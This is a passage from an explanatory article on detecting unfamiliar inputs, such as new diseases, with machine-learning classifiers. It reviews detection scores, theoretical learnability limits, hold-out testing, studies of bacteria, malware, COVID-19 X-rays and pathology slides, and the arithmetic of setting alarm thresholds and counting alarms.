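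Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without outlier exposure. The method improved detection on most collections of new categories, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed, for example through blur or noise. Outlier exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, which may include an ordinary pneumonia photographed by a new X-ray machine. A hospital that replaces its machines more often than it sees new diseases could easily lose more from the method than it gains.

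### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that these scores have a deeper problem that changing the formulas can't fix. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. The hospital wants to know whether the input comes from outside the known classes, which can be true even when the features are ordinary and the network is sure.

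They demonstrate this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified correctly about 95% of the time. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned to. In a similar test, a network that knew only cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it did real trucks.

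To estimate how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both the known and the new categories. Real detectors have no labelled examples of the new ones. They call the oracle's errors irreducible because a detector can't use information that the features don't contain. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but the oracle is still a demanding comparison.

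Features that carry no information about the new kind also make it harder to detect. In the two-feature example, the patient at (9, 0) has a greater distance than practically every known patient. If the network computes 98 more features that vary in the same way for everyone, the squared distance averages about 100 for a known patient and about 123 for the new one (25 from the two original features and 98 from the rest). Each varies randomly by around 14, so the new patient has a greater distance than a known patient only about 88% of the time. With 1,000 features, this falls to about 64%.

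Li and colleagues found a similar effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

Logit scores also failed on some images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers a network's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new categories, logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, received confidence scores in about the same range as images of known categories.

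They also tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the models accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average when scored by the highest softmax probability, and over 60% when scored by the other logit scores, including energy.

Their evidence from language is less convincing. A model that labels pairs of sentences as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" accepted about 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift. It is reasonable for a model to accept pairs it can label correctly.

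Combining several networks, as Guha Roy and colleagues did for skin diseases, might give better scores, as might other methods that estimate the uncertainty in a model's weights. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. If a hospital trained a model on millions of X-rays of known diseases, there would be very little uncertainty in the weights, but the hospital would be no less likely to encounter a new disease.

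Modelling how common each kind of input is doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is new depends on the ratio p(x | new) / p(x), and a model of the known inputs gives at best the denominator. For example, the Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a statistical model of the features, and when Li and colleagues deliberately made this model fit the known images worse, it became steadily better at detecting new categories. The next section covers a likelihood-ratio score for bacteria, which compares two such models and is meant to address this problem.

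### How far better networks help

The strongest reply is that the dog experiment used a very limited network. Training a network only to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require it to learn what makes a dog different, but training it on thousands of categories probably does. Dietterich and Guyer's results are consistent with this, since their detector improved when they trained the network on extra categories.

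Li and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for this reply. Across 54 ImageNet models, those that classified known images more accurately were generally better at detecting new categories. The relationship was nearly linear below about 75% accuracy. Above that, what the models had seen in pre-training mattered more. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from categories outside the usual 1,000, a detector using the highest logit accepted 80% of the images as familiar with a standard ResNet-50 and 45% with a very large model pre-trained on internet images.

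However, an AI system that still accepts 45% of new categories is not much of a safeguard. Even with this large model, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best practical score did considerably worse. Some of the best results for other models were unfairly helped by pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection. The ImageNet-OOD photographs were taken from that collection, so the models had already seen the supposedly new categories. No model can be pre-trained on a disease that has yet to appear, though broad pre-training might still teach it to recognise some of the signs.

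Accuracy on its own isn't a reliable guide to detection either. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet models that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then got slightly worse for some training methods that raised accuracy further.

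A more practical version of the reply is to choose the score to suit the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how neatly the classes are arranged, and used these measurements to predict a shortlist of scores that would work. They fitted the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another without showing it any unfamiliar images from the second. The shortfall from the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller with the shortlist than with the strongest single score used every time. That result assumes the best score on the shortlist is chosen, and a hospital would still have to make that choice.

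No score is clearly best for medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark in which no other score beat the highest softmax probability on every source of failure, and another in which feature-based scores performed best.

Broad pre-training also helps only if the useful features survive later training on a narrow task. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses networks that have lost nearly all variation except in the directions that separate the known classes. It proves that if new inputs also look like known ones in those directions, the two groups must have almost the same nearest-neighbour scores. In the two-feature example, a network that discarded the second feature would move the patient at (4, 6) to (4, 0), making the patient look like a typical case of disease B. A team that adapts a general image model to chest X-rays may want to check whether the general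 model's features detect unfamiliar inputs better than the adapted ones.

Few researchers have responded to Li and colleagues directly. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, partly supports them but also shows how a bad test can exaggerate the problem. One of his detectors had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The supposedly new category, office memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored the memos as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

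Even in the corrected tests, the detector did worse than a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the new type. For four types of document left out of the detector's training, it reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91, while the classifier reached 0.96 to 0.99 from the same measurements. The measurements contained the information needed to recognise the new type, but a detector trained only on the old types had no way to identify which part of it mattered. In a test on newsgroup messages, with a group about Mac hardware left out, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the classifier with labels reached only 0.88. These results come from a single independent researcher, but the pattern matches what Li and colleagues found with photographs.

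The scores are therefore most useful as a low-compute screen for inputs that differ from the known classes in ways the network already represents. The document results show that such inputs can come from categories fairly similar to the known ones. An unflagged X-ray is not evidence that the disease is a known one.

### When detection can be learned at all

All these results concern particular networks and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a more general result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. They proved that no method can work for every new kind without some restriction on what the new kinds can be.

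They imagine a method that receives n labelled examples of known classes and produces a rule, which gives each input either a known label or the answer "new". Detection is learnable if some method satisfies:

average of [R(rule produced) − R(best available rule)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows

R is the expected loss from the rule's errors. The same ε(n) must hold for every situation under consideration, where a situation specifies what known and new inputs look like and how common the new ones are. The method is given only known examples, so it can't distinguish between two situations that differ only in the new kind.

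This makes the rule fail when a new disease can look like a known one. Suppose 20% of patients with known diseases have X-rays that look the same as those of 50% of patients with a new disease, and everyone else is easy to classify. The rule has to either accept all the ambiguous X-rays or flag them all.

| Share of patients with the new disease | Errors if the rule accepts them | Errors if the rule flags them |
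|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% of all patients | 18% of all patients |
| 50% | 25% of all patients | 10% of all patients |

Accepting an X-ray is better when the new disease is rare, and flagging it is better when the disease is common. But the training set is the same in both cases, because it contains no one with the new disease. Whichever rule the method learns, it will do clearly worse than the best rule in at least one case, and a million more X-rays of old diseases wouldn't help.

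AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. One new disease might mostly cause an appearance A that is also seen in known patients, while another causes an appearance B. No single ranking detects both well, because the first requires ranking A as stranger than B and the second requires the opposite.

Such overlap is realistic, as the X-rays of COVID-19 patients showed.

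Detection can remain unlearnable even if old and new diseases never look alike. If a new disease could appear anywhere that the known ones don't, the detection rule has to match the exact boundary of the known ones. A finite training set leaves gaps, and in each gap known cases may be rare, or only new ones may occur. Fang and colleagues prove that a family of rules with a finite VC dimension can't handle every possibility when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The VC dimension measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into "known" and "new" in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

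For fully connected networks, a basic design, they show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically meet this condition, but even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about 10^24,082 possible versions, so a guarantee that relies on the number being finite is of little practical use.

The positive results need a restriction on which new kinds can occur. Fang and colleagues call the key requirement compatibility. For any given set of known diseases, there must be a single rule that is almost as good as possible both on the known cases and at flagging every new kind under consideration. If the inputs are bounded and the known cases can follow only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when compatibility holds. Compatibility can hold when new images differ clearly from the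 known ones in both content and style. It fails in the example with ambiguous X-rays, because accepting them is best for patients with known diseases and flagging them is best for patients with new ones.

The theorems show that a detector's success on the next new disease depends on an assumption about that disease, whether or not the builders have stated one. They don't show that any particular detector will fail, but Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect an algorithm that works universally. For a chest X-ray system, a reasonable assumption might be that the new disease changes at least one feature the network already computes by more than the known diseases do. The builders can then test the detector on diseases that meet this assumption and on ones that may not.

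*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results depend on how strictly learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require one learning rate for all situations. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker, "non-uniform" definition, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the situation, and several cases that were impossible to learn become learnable. This is a theoretical improvement, but a hospital that doesn't know which situation it is in still wouldn't know how many X-rays it needs.

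## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A team has to test its detector on a known disease left out of training, since the next new disease isn't available. It also has to choose a threshold, which determines how many alarms the staff get each day and how many patients with the new disease go unnoticed.

### Holding out a known disease

A hold-out test goes as follows:

1. Choose a disease with enough confirmed cases and remove every image of it from the training data, including images filed under another label.
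2. Train the classifier and the detector on the rest.
3. Set the threshold using only the diseases that remain.
4. Run the detector on fresh images of those diseases, which gives the false-alarm rate, and on the held-out disease, which gives the sensitivity.
5. Repeat with other diseases held out.

The first step, keeping the held-out category out of the training data, is easy to get wrong. The office memos in Balachandran's test seemed undetectable only because they had been in the training data. This kind of mistake is harder to rule out with a pre-trained network, because its builders may have trained it on public images of the held-out disease.

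Fang and colleagues proved that no detector works for every new kind, so the last step is needed. The worst result across several diseases is probably a better guide than the average.

A date split is a stricter version of the same test. The team trains on the categories known before a cutoff date and tests on those discovered later. This stops researchers from picking an easy category to hold out. It also accounts for any way later discoveries differ from earlier ones, perhaps because people tend to find common and distinctive kinds first. Medicine rarely gains enough new diseases in a decade for a date split, so the best example comes from bacteria.

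### Why foreign images flatter a detector

An image that doesn't belong in the system at all is much easier to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, describes two programs that separate standard photographs of the retina from other images, such as brain scans, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. One used only 39 simple measurements and relied most on whether the picture was round, with dark corners and a smooth texture.

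Such a filter is useful because people sometimes upload the wrong file. But a photograph of a retina with a new disease is also round with dark corners, so the perfect score provides no evidence about new diseases. VUNO also trained the programs on examples of both groups, which isn't possible for a detector of new diseases.

Many standard research tests have a milder form of this problem. When a detector trained on photographs of animals and vehicles flags house numbers, it may be responding to differences in colour, background or sharpness that a new lung disease wouldn't produce. The test is fair for a hospital only if the hospital expects unfamiliar inputs to differ that much from its training images.

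### New bacteria, split by year of discovery

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a test from the history of bacterial discoveries. Programs can identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, which could help doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. Scientists keep discovering new classes of bacteria, and the paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria still unknown.

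They divided the classes by date:

| Discovered | Classes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 10 | Training, and the known side of the test |
| 2011 to 2016 | 60 | Choosing the detector's settings |
| After 2016 | 60 | Final test |

The middle group makes the test realistic because a team in 2016 could have adjusted its detector using bacteria discovered since 2011, but not bacteria that nobody had found yet. Ren and colleagues cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines, and the detector had to judge each fragment separately.

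They first tried a generative model, which estimates how probable an input is. Theirs reads a fragment from left to right and predicts each letter (A, C, G or T) from the ones before it. Adding up the logarithms of these predictions gives the log-likelihood of the fragment:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log p(x₂₅₀ | x₁, ..., x₂₄₉)

A detector that flagged bacteria as new when a model trained on known ones gave their DNA a low likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of DNA letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A new bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood just because it had a favourable mix of letters.

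Their solution was to train a second model, called the background model, on the same fragments after replacing some of the letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy most of the patterns specific to the known bacteria but leave the overall mix of letters roughly intact. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_main(x) − log p_background(x)

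A low value suggests a new kind. Suppose the two models give these log-likelihoods:

| Fragment | Main model | Background model | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacterium | −330 | −345 | 15 |
| New bacterium with a favourable mix of letters | −325 | −328 | 3 |

By the main model alone, the new bacterium looks more familiar, because its score of −325 is higher than the known bacterium's −330. But the background model gives the new bacterium's fragment nearly as high a likelihood, so that likelihood comes mostly from the mix of letters. The known bacterium contains patterns that only the main model has learned, so its ratio is much higher.

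Li and colleagues object that a model of known inputs provides only half of what Bayes' rule requires. The background model partly answers this objection by providing the other half, a rough guess about what new bacteria look like. It assumes that they have a similar mix of letters to known bacteria but few of the same patterns. The guess will be poor for a new bacterium that shares many patterns with a known one.

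The table compares the methods on the bacteria and on a simpler test, in which the known inputs were pictures of clothing and the new ones were handwritten digits.

| Method | AUROC, digits among clothing | AUROC, new bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 |
| Likelihood alone | 0.089 | 0.626 |
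| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the second-best method in the table on digits but close to guessing on bacteria, so anyone who had chosen it from the digits test would have ended up with a nearly useless detector of new bacteria. Ren and colleagues suggest this happened because digits are quite distinct from clothing, while the new bacteria are scattered among the known ones on the same family tree.

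The likelihood ratio was the best method on both tests, but its AUROC of 0.755 is modest. With a threshold that classified 80% of one group correctly, it still misclassified 47% of the other, compared with 67% for softmax. With the random letter changes alone, the AUROC was 0.732. Adding a penalty that stops the background model from memorising its training data raised it to 0.755.

New bacteria were harder to detect when they were closely related to a known class. Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each new class to the nearest known one. The correlation between this distance and the AUROC was 0.57 for the likelihood ratio and 0.28 for the average of 20 classifiers. Distance therefore explains a good part of why some bacteria were harder to detect than others, but far from all of it.

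The detector scored only 250 letters at a time. A laboratory usually gets many fragments from one blood sample, so it might do better by combining their scores, if it could tell which fragments came from the same bacterium. But the test had only ten known classes, which made it much simpler than real diagnosis would be.

### New families of malware

Classifiers of malicious software have the same problem, because security companies sort it into families and new families appear regularly. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen, 2018) tested a detector on 10,260 Windows programs from nine families, training on six families chosen at random and treating the other three as new. A second test used 986 Android programs.

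The method trains a network to place programs from the same family close together and programs from different families far apart. The loss it minimises is the average squared distance between each program and its family's mean, minus the squared distance between the two closest family means. A program's novelty score is its squared distance to the nearest family mean.

| | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, new method |
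|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| Android | 0.776 | 0.856 |

These results look better than those for bacteria, but the random split is a weakness. It can put a 2015 family in the training data and a 2012 family in the test, although a security company could not have trained on the 2015 family when the 2012 one appeared. If later families reuse code from earlier ones or change it to avoid detection, the order could matter a lot. In a time-ordered test, the company would train on every family known by a certain date and test on the families that appeared in the next year. The test would also include programs from known families collected that year, because old families change too and can set off false alarms.

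Hassen also measured the area under the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, the only part that most users could tolerate. The largest possible area there is 0.1, so the new method's scores of 0.062 on Windows and 0.030 on Android mean that it caught an average of 62% and 30% of new malware over that range. With ordinary training, the Android figure was under 7%. That detector would have been practically useless at any acceptable rate of false alarms, although its AUROC of 0.776 suggests that it was only mediocre.

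### COVID-19 as the held-out disease

COVID-19 is a natural choice for a hold-out test because X-rays collected before the outbreak can't include it. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19-CT-CXR*, trained a detector on 37,829 chest X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. These showed 14 kinds of abnormality or none. The researchers then tested the detector on 184 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 184 others.

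The AUROC was 0.828. The detector flagged 77% of the COVID-19 images (about 142) and 23.5% of the others (about 43). This looks like encouraging evidence that a detector could have flagged COVID-19 without being trained on it.

However, the two groups of images came from different sources. The 184 ordinary X-rays came from the NIH collection, like the training data, while a program extracted the COVID-19 X-rays from figures in medical articles. Journals shrink and compress their figures, and authors crop them or add arrows and letters. A detector could score well by separating journal images from NIH images, whatever disease they showed. Peng and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

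There is no proof that the detector was responding to the source of the X-rays, but a simple control could have tested for it. If X-rays of old diseases taken from journal articles had set off the detector about as often as the COVID-19 ones, it would have been responding mostly to the source. The researchers had already used their program to collect CT scans of influenza from articles, so they could probably have collected influenza X-rays the same way. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the 0.828 is due to the disease and how much to the source.

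Even with a perfect control for the source, published cases could differ from those seen in an ordinary clinic. Researchers may publish extreme cases rather than typical ones, as Peng and colleagues point out about their influenza scans. A detector that catches 77% of published COVID-19 cases might therefore catch a smaller share of the COVID-19 patients who come to a clinic.

Chharia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis*, trained their program on normal X-rays and X-rays of bacterial pneumonia, and held out COVID-19 and two older coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. A pre-trained network turns each image into 512 features, and the program draws boxes around the training examples in that feature space. An X-ray gets a membership score for each box, which is 1 if it falls inside and lower the further outside it is. If its highest score is below a threshold, the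 program reports a new disease.

The researchers used a different threshold for each disease: 0.50 for SARS, 0.45 for MERS and 0.70 for COVID-19. They chose each one based on the program's performance on images of that disease. X-rays that scored below the threshold counted as new, so a score of 0.60 meant a new disease in the COVID-19 test but a known one in the other two. A hospital in January 2020 had no COVID-19 images to use in choosing the 0.70 threshold. If it had used the MERS threshold, it would have missed every COVID-19 X-ray that scored between 0.45 and 0.70.

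For a fair test, the researchers could have chosen one threshold using the earlier outbreaks, SARS and MERS, and then applied it unchanged to COVID-19.

The source of the images is also a problem. Chharia and colleagues combined two public collections, one of them assembled for COVID-19 research. Most of the coronavirus images probably came from that collection and most of the others from the second, so the program may have learned to tell the collections apart. The experiments don't support the paper's claim that its model could give "an early warning of a future pandemic", because they gave the program information that nobody has before an outbreak.

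### Recent tests on medical images

Larger medical tests now include unfamiliar inputs of varying difficulty. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used over 14,700 microscope slides of tissue. In most of the tests, the known classes were the two most common types of lung cancer, and the unfamiliar slides ranged from tissue with a completely different stain to rare lung cancers.

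Their detector, ZIO, uses a large network that other researchers had trained to match slides with written reports. For each known cancer, ZIO averages the network's features for one example slide and for a written description. It then measures how similar a new slide is to each average. If even the best match is poor, ZIO counts the slide as unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC | Accepted as familiar, with 5% false alarms |
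|---|---|---|
| Different stain | 0.9996 | 0.1% |
| Brain tumour (glioblastoma) | 0.989 | 5% |
| Colon cancer | 0.987 | 6% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.966 | 19% |
| Breast cancer | 0.951 | 25% |
| Uterine cancer | 0.937 | 38% |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.870 | Not reported |

The rare lung cancers are the closest to a new disease in the organ the classifier was built for, and they were the hardest of these to detect. The best of the five rival methods in that test, the Mahalanobis distance, reached an AUROC of 0.797. ZIO did much better on harmless lung conditions, including some that resemble cancer, with AUROCs of about 0.97.

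A team that tests a detector only on the disease it expects to be hardest may pick the wrong one, because human judgements of similarity do not always predict which diseases a detector will miss. In tests by Kahya and colleagues, the detector accepted 38% of the uterine cancer slides but only 6% of the colon cancer slides. They had expected uterine cancer to be easier, since colon cancer shares its gland-like structure with one of the known lung cancers.

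Unlike the COVID-19 studies, this study also allows a check on the effect of the slides' source. The known slides in the main tests came from one research consortium, and the breast cancer slides came from that consortium and two others. The AUROC was 0.951 for breast cancer slides from the shared consortium and 0.955 and 0.957 for those from the other two. If ZIO had mainly been detecting the source, it should have done much worse on the slides from the shared consortium. The check doesn't cover the rare lung cancers, whose slides came from a different consortium than the known slides in that test.

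Pre-training may also have helped ZIO, because the underlying network may have been trained on slides or reports about these cancers. The rival methods used features from the same network, so pre-training doesn't explain ZIO's lead over them.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found another exception to the rule that new things are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. They tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks, mostly by looking for foreign marks in ordinary images. One network classified skin lesions, which are reddish on average. For this network, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC on images with red ink than on those with black ink, even though black ink looks less like a lesion.

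The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Anthony and colleagues argue that detectors are likewise better at flagging an oddity that resembles what the classifier has learned to look for.

For dissimilar colours, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on a network's features and 1.5 for those based on its confidence. To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers digitally changed the colours of the marks, and the effect remained for most methods. They also tested X-ray classifiers that detect enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares added to the X-rays more easily than dark ones. When the researchers trained the classifiers on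 X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect.

The researchers attribute this to how much colour already varies among ordinary images. Because the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this variation, even a very unusual colour may add little to the score. Removing the five feature directions that responded most to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. But the researchers needed images with coloured marks to find those directions, so a hospital would have to know in advance what kind of oddity to prepare for. Training with randomly altered colours was less reliable, and strong alterations lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 percentage points.

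The medical tests in this study used ink, colour charts and artificial squares, not new diseases, so they are tests of covariate shift. Still, the finding suggests a useful addition to a hold-out test. If a classifier looks for cloudy areas in the lungs, a team could hold out one disease that causes them and another that mainly shows up elsewhere, such as in the ribs or the lining of the chest. The classifier might be more likely to miss the second, even though it looks less like anything the classifier knows.

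*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each new scan against the training images without the developer having to share them. It trains a network to tell that one scan apart from all the training images. If the network succeeds after only a few rounds, the scan is probably unfamiliar. The hospital keeps the scan and the developer keeps the training images, and they exchange only the network's weights. This avoids the privacy problem of the nearest-neighbour score, but training a network for every patient takes far more computation. Wagner and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing ones across 12 detection tasks on skin images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and tissue slides.

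### How many alarms are real

A new disease is rare at first, so most alarms will be false even with a fairly good detector. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, 5 of them from patients with the new disease. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary scans and catches 40% of the new disease, it will raise about 50 false alarms a day and 2 correct ones, on average.

- Of the 995 ordinary scans, it flags about 50.
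- Of the 5 scans from patients with the new disease, it flags 2 and misses 3.

The staff get about 52 alarms, of which 2 are real. An alarm therefore has about a 4% chance of being right. The general formula for this precision is:

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of scans that show the new disease. In the example, s is 0.4, f is 0.05 and r is 0.005.

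Published tests usually hide this problem because they use a much higher proportion of unfamiliar inputs than a hospital would see. Ren and colleagues used equal numbers of known and new inputs, as did Peng and colleagues, who reported a precision of 77%. If 5 of every 1,000 scans were real cases, the same detector would flag about 4 of them and raise about 234 false alarms, a precision of under 2%. Sensitivity and false-alarm rate don't depend on how common the disease is, so they are much more useful than precision for comparing detectors.

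Precision also improves as an outbreak grows. If 50 of the 1,000 scans showed the new disease, the detector in the example would flag 20 of them along with about 48 ordinary scans, and nearly a third of the alarms would be real. Precision is therefore lowest in the first days, when a warning would be most valuable. The two real alarms a day may still form a pattern over time, a possibility discussed in the next section.

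### Setting the threshold

To see how much a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity, suppose the novelty scores of ordinary scans and of scans showing the new disease both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the mean for the new disease is 1.39 standard deviations higher. These assumptions match the example and give an AUROC of 0.84, close to the COVID-19 result in the study by Peng and colleagues.

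| False-alarm rate | New disease caught | False alarms per day | Real cases flagged per day | Real cases missed per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 199 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 10% | 54% | 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 1% | 18% | 10 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 18% |

No row combines a high detection rate with few false alarms. The hospital can catch most of the cases if it accepts 100 or more false alarms a day, but a detector set to give few false alarms misses nearly all of them.

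One way to choose a false-alarm rate is to count the extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. Moving from a rate of 1% to 5% adds about 40 false alarms a day and catches about 1.1 more patients, which is about 35 false alarms per additional patient. From 5% to 10%, the figure is about 69, and from 10% to 20% it is about 121. If the hospital is willing to check 50 ordinary scans to find one more patient with a new disease, it should choose a rate of around 5%.

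The right threshold depends on what the staff do with an alarm. If a radiologist only spends a minute rechecking the scan, 50 false alarms take less than an hour. If each alarm leads to isolation and a laboratory test, even 10 a day may be too many. The threshold also depends on how common the disease is, which nobody knows before it appears. With half as many cases, there would be about twice as many false alarms for each additional patient detected.

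A team can set the false-alarm rate without any images of a new disease. It runs the detector on recent scans of known diseases and sets the threshold so that only 5% of them score above it. Hassen did something similar with the training data, setting the threshold so that 1% of the examples scored above it. Scans that the network didn't train on are safer, because a network often fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on training examples may produce more false alarms than planned.

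Using more scans also makes the threshold more reliable. With 200 scans, only 10 lie above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 2,000, the likely range is about 4% to 6%. The scans should also come from the hospital's current machines and patients, since a threshold set on last year's images may produce many more alarms after the hospital replaces its X-ray machine.

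A team can't set the sensitivity in the same way, because it depends on a disease that doesn't exist yet. It can only apply the fixed threshold to each held-out disease and report the share of cases the detector catches. For the pathology detector, at a 5% false-alarm rate, that share ranged from 62% for uterine cancer to 95% for the brain tumour. A hospital that reads only the average would be unprepared for a new disease that is as hard to detect as uterine cancer.

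## From flagged cases to a confirmed new category

A single flagged scan is weak evidence of a new disease. In the example hospital from the previous section, about 24 of every 25 alarms were false, and even an unusual scan may show a rare but known disease or a patient who moved during the scan. A new disease affects a group of patients, so the alarms become useful when staff review many of them together.

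### Counting alarms over time

The hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and its detector flags 5% of the ordinary ones, which gives about 50 alarms a day when there is no new disease. If each scan has the same independent chance of setting off an alarm, the standard deviation of the daily count is:

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

The count therefore falls between 43 and 57 on about two days in three. If 20 patients a day have the new disease, the detector catches 40% of them, or 8, and flags 49 of the other 980 scans, so the expected count is 57. That wouldn't stand out, because chance alone produces 57 or more alarms on about one ordinary day in six. Over a longer period, the extra alarms add up faster than the random variation does.

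| Period | Usual alarms | Standard deviation | Alarms with 20 new cases a day | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 6.9 | 57 | 1.0 |
| One week | 350 | 18 | 399 | 2.7 |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 36 | 1,596 | 5.4 |

Chance alone would produce a week with 399 alarms only about once in five years. With 5 new cases a day instead of 20, the excess would be less than 2 alarms a day, and the hospital would need nearly four months to gather equally strong evidence. Hospitals can shorten the wait by combining their counts. Seven hospitals of this size, each with 20 new cases a day, would have as much evidence after one day as a single hospital would have after a week.

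A stricter threshold works about as well for counting, although it misses more individual patients. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector in the example catches only 18% of the new cases, but it also usually flags only 10 patients a day. Twenty new cases a day raise that count to about 13, which over a week is an excess of 2.8 standard deviations. A hospital that wants early warning of an outbreak could therefore use the stricter threshold and have a fifth as many false alarms to check.

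These figures all depend on the false-alarm rate staying at 5% (or 1%), but in practice it drifts. Suppose the hospital installs a new X-ray machine that takes 100 of the 1,000 daily scans, and the detector flags 12% of its images because they look slightly different. The expected count rises to 57, the same as with the new disease. A bad influenza season or a few very ill patients who are X-rayed every day can also raise the count. In the 24 US hospitals that used the sepsis model, cancelled operations alone raised the share of patients with an alert.

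Splitting the count by machine, ward and date helps to separate these explanations. An excess that starts on the day a machine is installed and stays confined to that machine probably isn't caused by disease. But a new disease could also produce an excess on one machine if patients are too ill to stand and staff X-ray them in bed with the portable machine.

### What a cluster of scans may have in common

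The staff can also check whether the flagged scans resemble one another. Scans from patients with the same new disease may lie close together in feature space, while fifty unrelated oddities should be scattered across it.

Scans can also cluster for reasons unrelated to disease. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) describes a two-dimensional map of the features of a large public collection of chest X-rays, in which similar images lie close together. The two main clusters corresponded to the direction of the X-ray beam, back to front or front to back. Most of the small clusters around them each came from a single patient, and one contained 46 X-rays of one person and one of somebody else. The map also revealed 92 side views in a collection meant to contain only frontal ones. In a second collection, the unusual images included some with noise, stripes or poor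 alignment.

A hospital can easily remove some of these false groups by counting each patient once and comparing scans only with others taken from the same angle, but someone still has to look at the scans afterward.

### How category discovery works

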